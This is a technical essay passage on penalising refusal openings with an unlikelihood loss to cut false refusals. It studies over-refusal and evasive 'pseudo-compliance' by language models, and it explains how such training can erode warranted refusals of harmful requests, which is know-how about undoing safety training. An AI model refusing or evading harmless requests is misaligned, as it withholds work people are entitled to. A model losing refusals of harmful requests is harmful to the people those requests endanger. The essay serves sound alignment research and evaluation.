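A high score predicts more displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. When more than 15% were kept, refusal rates fell again. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and note that developers have often used DPO successfully.

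### What carries over from DPO

An unlikelihood penalty differs from DPO in ways that make this failure less likely. Its usual form includes a separate likelihood loss for the correct token, so it can't improve without limit while that token disappears. If training does not raise the loss on an example, the correct token's probability must stay at or above

its starting value × (1 − starting probability of the candidate)^α

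With "To" at 0.06, "I" at 0.80 and α at 1, that floor is 0.012. This is weak protection, but the DPO loss has no such floor. (The formula follows from the definition of the loss, and it doesn't hold for every example when training lowers only the average loss.)

The training data also differ. When the penalty targets false refusals, the loss contrasts an answer with a refusal, and such dissimilar pairs tended to have low CHES scores in Razin and colleagues' data. The risk would be greater if a developer used the penalty to improve the wording of warranted refusals, because penalising "I'm sorry" while raising the probability of a better-phrased refusal of the same harmful request would again pair two refusals.

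In both methods, though, the loss specifies what should become less probable but doesn't fully control what replaces it. A shift from refusal to compliance is welcome when the request is harmless but is a safety failure when the request is harmful.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the decline of preferred responses under DPO by the squeezing effect, in which most of the probability one output loses goes to the most likely alternative. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, shows that in a simplified model where only the last layer changes, the penalised output always becomes less likely and the most likely alternative always becomes more likely. Other likely outputs tend to rise too, and unlikely ones tend to fall. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference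 Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of simplified model and notes that several of the model's predictions also hold in real fine-tuning.

In Ren's DPO experiments, the model's confidence fell in preferred, rejected and even unrelated responses, but rose in a sequence built from the model's most likely token at each position. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern when DPO trains models to prefer correct code.

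In the simplified model, however, the squeezing cancels out if one step raises one token and lowers another after the same text. Ren answers that two responses share the same preceding text only until their words diverge. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the two updates can cancel fully only at the first token. In a small test with a 16-token vocabulary, paired updates still concentrated probability on a few tokens as training continued.

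When a penalty on refusal openings uses the token-level loss, much of the squeezing should cancel, because the loss raises the correct token at the same position where it lowers the refusal opening. The sequence-level loss has no correct token to raise, so none of the squeezing cancels.

Suppose the text so far is "I", and the next token is "cannot" with probability 0.95, "'m" (as in "I'm sorry") with 0.03 and "can" with 0.02. If a sequence-level penalty on "cannot" could move each logit separately in small steps, then by the time "cannot" reached 0.10, "'m" would be at about 0.77 and "can" at about 0.13. Most of the probability removed from "cannot" would go to the most likely alternative, which also begins a refusal.

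*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that already have low probability under the model but whose gradients DPO does not shrink enough. The unlikelihood loss does shrink these gradients, but it still makes sense to penalise the openings the model uses often rather than every opening on a long general list, since penalising rare ones has little benefit.

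Lowering the probability of certain outputs may also have advantages. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the part of DPO that makes rejected responses less likely restrains the rest of the training early on, and it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. This is a reason to control the penalty's strength rather than rule the penalty out.

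### Spread to harmful requests

Warranted and false refusals often begin with the same words, and the model uses the same unembedding for "I" in both. Lowering the probability of "I" on a harmless request therefore tends to lower it on harmful ones too. Lu and colleagues found that refusals learned on harmful requests during safety training carried over to harmless requests that resemble them. Penalizing refusals of those harmless requests should likewise reduce refusals of harmful ones.

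Suppose, using invented numbers, that a penalty lowers the logit of a refusal opening by 3 on a harmless request, and 80% of that change carries over to harmful ones. An opening with a probability of 0.98 on a blatantly harmful request would fall to 0.82, and greedy decoding would still produce a refusal. On a less obvious harmful request, an opening at 0.90 would fall to 0.45, and greedy decoding might no longer choose it. Warranted refusals that were least certain before the penalty are most at risk, and a test made up of blatant requests could miss their loss.

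The penalty probably has its strongest effect on the harmless requests whose activations most resemble those of harmful requests, so these requests may also produce the most carry-over.

In Qi, Lyu and colleagues' decoding test, weakening the refusal tokens on every request lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of warranted refusals by about four percentage points. A trained penalty could reduce that rate less, because the model can learn which requests warrant refusal, or more, because training changes shared parameters. In a model with shallow alignment, little after the opening would stop a harmful answer.

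Uniform refusals may be especially easy to undo. Huang and colleagues predict that later fine-tuning reverses alignment more readily when the model was aligned on less diverse responses, and their controlled experiments on safety training support this. If so, a strong penalty would be a poor choice for a model that learned to refuse from a single template.

### Refusal examples and a KL constraint

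Two safeguards follow from these results. The training data should include harmful requests with refusals as their targets, and the loss should limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour on those requests. If L_harmless is the loss on harmless requests, including the penalty, the total is

L_harmless + λ E[ −log P(r | x) ] + μ E[ Σₜ KL( P_orig ‖ P ) ]

Here x is a harmful request, r is its refusal, P_orig is the model before this training, and P is the current model. The KL divergence compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position of the refusal. The constants λ and μ weight the two safeguards.

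The refusal examples counter the spread directly by making the refusal opening more likely on harmful requests while the penalty makes it less likely on harmless ones. Lu and colleagues tested a version without the penalty, adding harmless look-alikes to their ordinary safety training. The share of safe responses to harmful test requests rose from 72% to 77% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed at 95% in Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 93% to 91% in Llama-3-8B. *FalseReject* (2025) presents a dataset of contextual safety examples and reports that reasoning models trained only on general data rarely refused harmless requests but did very badly on safety tests. Adding the dataset's examples greatly improved safety while false refusals stayed rare.

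The refusals should vary in wording, because a single template could cause new false refusals, as the fixed openings did in *Refuse without Refusal*.

The KL term protects more than the tokens in the example refusals, because it compares the whole distribution at each position. If the probability of "I" fell from 0.95 to 0.50 on a harmful request and all other tokens shared the difference, the divergence would be 0.49. A fall to 0.94 would give only 0.001. The constraint should leave out harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, because it would preserve those refusals.

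*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares two ways to preserve safety when the fine-tuning data undermine it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, constraining the tokens most relevant to safety gave much better results on all three safety measures than adding 500 safe examples, but accuracy on the fine-tuning task was lower (87.8% versus 90.8%). The method constrains selected tokens instead of using this KL term, and it is meant to preserve safety, not to reduce false refusals.

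Neither safeguard directly covers harmful requests outside the training data. The most useful harmful requests to include are therefore close counterparts of the harmless requests on which refusal openings are penalized, such as a question about killing a person to match the one about killing a Python process.

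## What the penalty costs in fluency, and how to measure it

Good answers can also begin with words such as "I", so a penalty strong enough to remove false refusals may make a model worse at ordinary writing. People usually call this a loss of fluency, but the term covers several properties that need separate measurements.

### Measuring fluency

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of T tokens,

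perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, and lower values are better.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so damage to openings barely changes it. Suppose a penalty makes "I" ten times less probable at the start of a good 100-token answer that begins with "I", and changes nothing else. The answer's average loss rises by (log 10)/100, or 0.023, so its perplexity rises by only 2.3%. If one good answer in ten begins with "I", the overall rise is no more than about 0.2%. Tests of this penalty should therefore measure the loss on the first few tokens separately.

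Repetition is the share of four-word phrases in a response that repeat an earlier one, or 1 − (distinct phrases / all phrases). To measure the variety of openings, a tester can count how often each word begins a response, over many responses, and compare those frequencies with the ones in good answers. This check is needed because a model that began every answer with "To" could do well on perplexity and repetition and still be tiresome to read.

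Judging grammar and overall quality usually requires a person, or another model, to choose between two texts. Lin, Han and Joty had two native speakers pick the better of two continuations, judging relevance, grammar and readability together. These comparisons can catch broken sentences that perplexity misses, but they don't show which fault decided the choice.

### How a penalty can damage text

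The penalty harms fluency most directly by suppressing common words even where they belong. A user who asks for an apology note to a friend probably wants one that begins "I'm sorry", but a model trained against that phrase may avoid it.

Suppressing one fault can also worsen another. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used the loss to stop dialogue models from copying their source material. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations based on encyclopedia text, the penalty cut the share of copied phrases from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within a response rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both faults together brought both below their original levels, with copying at 31.3% and repetition at 0.9%. On another dataset, the copying penalty alone reduced both.

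Penalizing a token partway through a phrase can produce a sentence that makes no sense. Some models split "I can't" into three tokens, "I", "can" and "'t". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "I can" a model gives "'t" a probability of 0.97, "not" 0.02 and "help" 0.01. If a penalty lowers "'t" to 0.10 and the others rise in proportion, "not" gets 0.60 and "help" gets 0.30. "I can not" is the same refusal with a different spelling. But if the model writes "I can help", its activations may still favour a refusal, which could lead to a sentence like "I can help with that request because it may cause harm."

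### Costs in earlier uses of the loss

Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles with and without their penalty on repetition. They measured perplexity on other articles and repetition in greedy continuations. Crowdworkers then chose the more natural of two continuations.

| Training | Perplexity | Repetition | Preferred to likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 25.64 | 44.2% | – |
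| Token-level penalty | 26.91 | 28.3% | 57% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 25.42 | 13.7% | 71% |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8% | 82% |

Perplexity is a poor guide to these preferences. The model trained with both penalties predicted text slightly worse than the one trained on likelihood alone, yet crowdworkers preferred it in 41 of 50 comparisons. (The 57% comes from only 30 comparisons and could be chance.) The gain was large because the original model's repetition was so obvious, compared with 0.6% in human text. A penalty on refusal openings has no such fault to correct in unrelated text, so any change it makes there is likely to be for the worse.

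Two studies of GPT-2 medium found opposite effects of the sequence-level penalty on perplexity. Welleck and colleagues got a perplexity of 15.82 after fine-tuning on likelihood alone and 18.49, or 17% higher, after fine-tuning with the penalty. They describe the penalty as maintaining quality, which is true relative to the original GPT-2 (20.75) but not relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalised model may also have had less ordinary training, since half of its updates used the penalty. Lagutin and colleagues found a small benefit, with a perplexity of 13.27 with the penalty and 13.83 without it.

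The token-level penalty reduced fluency more. When Lin, Han and Joty applied it to the same model, perplexity rose from 13.17 without the penalty to 14.91 at a weight of 0.5, 16.52 at 1.0 and 19.63 at 1.5. They were promoting a rival method, but a large increase is plausible, given how many words this version penalises. At a weight of 1.0, perplexity also rose on text unlike the training data, by 21% on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and by 7.5% on film reviews.

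Li, Roller and colleagues varied the weight over a much wider range. Their dialogue model overused common words, so they penalised the words it generated, multiplying the loss for each word c by

p_model(c) × log [ p_model(c) / p_human(c) ]

where the two p's are the word's share of the model's output and of human text. Only overused words get a penalty. The table divides the vocabulary into four groups by how often people use them.

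| Penalty weight α | Perplexity | Frequent words | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Human text | – | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A weight of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds because the multipliers are tiny. A word that makes up 5% of the model's output and 4% of human text has a multiplier of about 0.011.

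At the highest weight, the model used frequent words, which the penalty targeted, about as often as people do, but its perplexity was 26% higher. It also overused medium-frequency words and barely increased its use of the rarest ones. Human judges still preferred the penalised model to the original at both weights they evaluated.

The closest parallel to false refusals is an experiment on contradictions. A model was trained on consistent replies with the likelihood loss and penalised for every token of about 110,000 contradictory replies. On test data, the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while the perplexity of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

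With the penalty, the probability the model gave a sentence also depended more on context. After a statement that included "I do not like running though", the perplexity of "I love running" was 25.5 under ordinary training and 226.9 with the penalty. After "I do like running though", the perplexity fell from 26.2 to 3.1. This is encouraging, because a refusal must likewise become improbable after one request and stay probable after another that differs by a word or two. But the model had many examples of both kinds, and the test scored only sentences that the researchers supplied. A model could give a low probability to every contradiction in the test and still contradict itself with different wording, and it could still refuse the same way.

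### What limits the damage

The loss of fluency depends heavily on how many tokens are penalised. In another experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised randomly chosen tokens in the model's own continuations.

| Tokens penalised | Perplexity | Repetition | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 42.9% | 10,600 |
| 10% | 24.3 | 25.3% | 9,900 |
| 90% | 26.5 | 43.4% | 5,300 |

With 90% of tokens penalised, the model repeated itself as much as before and used half as many different words.

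Unlearning by gradient ascent is a more extreme case, because it also penalises ordinary words such as "the" and "of", and it can reduce a model to gibberish. Applying the unlikelihood loss to a short list of refusal openings should be much less likely to cause such a collapse. But a sequence-level penalty on every word of a refusal would also penalise ordinary words, and the experiment with random tokens suggests that the loss's fading gradient doesn't prevent all the damage.

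A developer can limit the damage further by giving the penalty a small weight and applying it only to the first few tokens of responses to harmless requests. The likelihood loss on good answers also helps, because it shifts the removed probability toward the tokens in those answers.

The multiplier that Li, Roller and colleagues used could also end the penalty automatically. If a model begins 30% of its responses to harmless requests with "I", and good answers begin with it 10% of the time, the multiplier is 0.30 × log 3, or 0.33. It falls to zero as the model's share approaches 10%, so the penalty ends before "I" becomes too rare. But because the multiplier depends only on overall shares, it is the same whether the model uses "I" to begin good advice or refusals.

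A KL term can protect fluency as well as warranted refusals if it also covers unrelated text and harmless requests that the model already answers. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 on one of these requests, and any probability "I" loses is spread across the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. Lowering "I" to 0.05 produces a divergence of 0.02, while lowering it to 0.01 produces 0.14. The term penalizes the near-removal of a common word much more than a modest shift.

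### Why counting refusal phrases misleads

Searches for stock phrases already miss some refusals, and they become much less reliable after this training because the penalty makes those phrases less likely. They then count a reworded refusal, such as "That isn't a suitable topic", as an answer. On harmful requests, this mistake counts warranted refusals as compliance and exaggerates the loss of safety.

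A language model judge helps only if its standard is strict enough. *Refuse without Refusal* defines pseudo-compliance as responses that appear to comply but partly refuse, deflect or dwell on ethical caveats. Kim and Kim had five graduate students grade 550 responses to harmless requests. The responses came from the Llama model trained on reasons without refusal statements, so they may resemble what a penalty on stock openings would produce.

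Kim and Kim then compared three automatic judges with the human grades, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A judge with strict instructions scored 0.81, and WildGuard, a common refusal classifier, scored 0.60. The judge they had written for harmful requests scored 0.48, because it accepted vague alternatives and refusals followed by generic suggestions. It had classified 118 of 120 examples correctly when they validated it for their safety tests, so a judge that works well on harmful requests can be unreliable on harmless ones. Only one person graded each response, so the study doesn't measure how often people would disagree.

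### A fair test

A fair test of the penalty needs four readings:

1. The share of harmless requests that get a full answer.
2. The share of harmful requests that the model refuses, in any words.
3. The share of harmless requests that get a partial or evasive answer.
4. Fluency on unrelated text, including perplexity, the loss on the first few tokens, repetition and a blind comparison by human judges.

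The test requests should be absent from the training data, and the harmful ones should include less obvious cases, where the model is most likely to lose warranted refusals. Testers should sample several responses to each request instead of using greedy decoding. They also need a control model trained on the same good answers for the same number of steps, but without the penalty. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an improvement came from the penalty or from training on the answers.

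Capability tests can't replace measuring fluency, because they mostly check whether an answer is correct. Their averages can also hide changes in individual scores. In *Refuse without Refusal*, removing the refusal statement from the training data lowered Llama's average over six benchmarks only from 54.1% to 53.3%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 52.3% to 46.5%. Mistral's MMLU score rose by a similar amount, so the removal may not have caused Llama's drop.

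In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 200 harmless requests, 200 harmful ones and a collection of unrelated text.

| Measurement | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal phrases on harmless requests | 32% | 2% |
| Full answers to harmless requests | 60% | 62% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 96% | 85% |
| Partial or evasive answers to harmless requests | 5% | 13% |
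| Perplexity on unrelated text | 12.0 | 13.1 |

The model still refuses 25% of harmless requests, down from 35%. The phrase count shows a drop from 32% to 2% because it misses refusals with new wording, which are nearly all of those that remain. Most of the requests the model no longer refuses now get partial or evasive answers. It fully answers only four more requests out of 200, a difference that could easily be chance. It has also lost 22 warranted refusals and predicts unrelated text less well.
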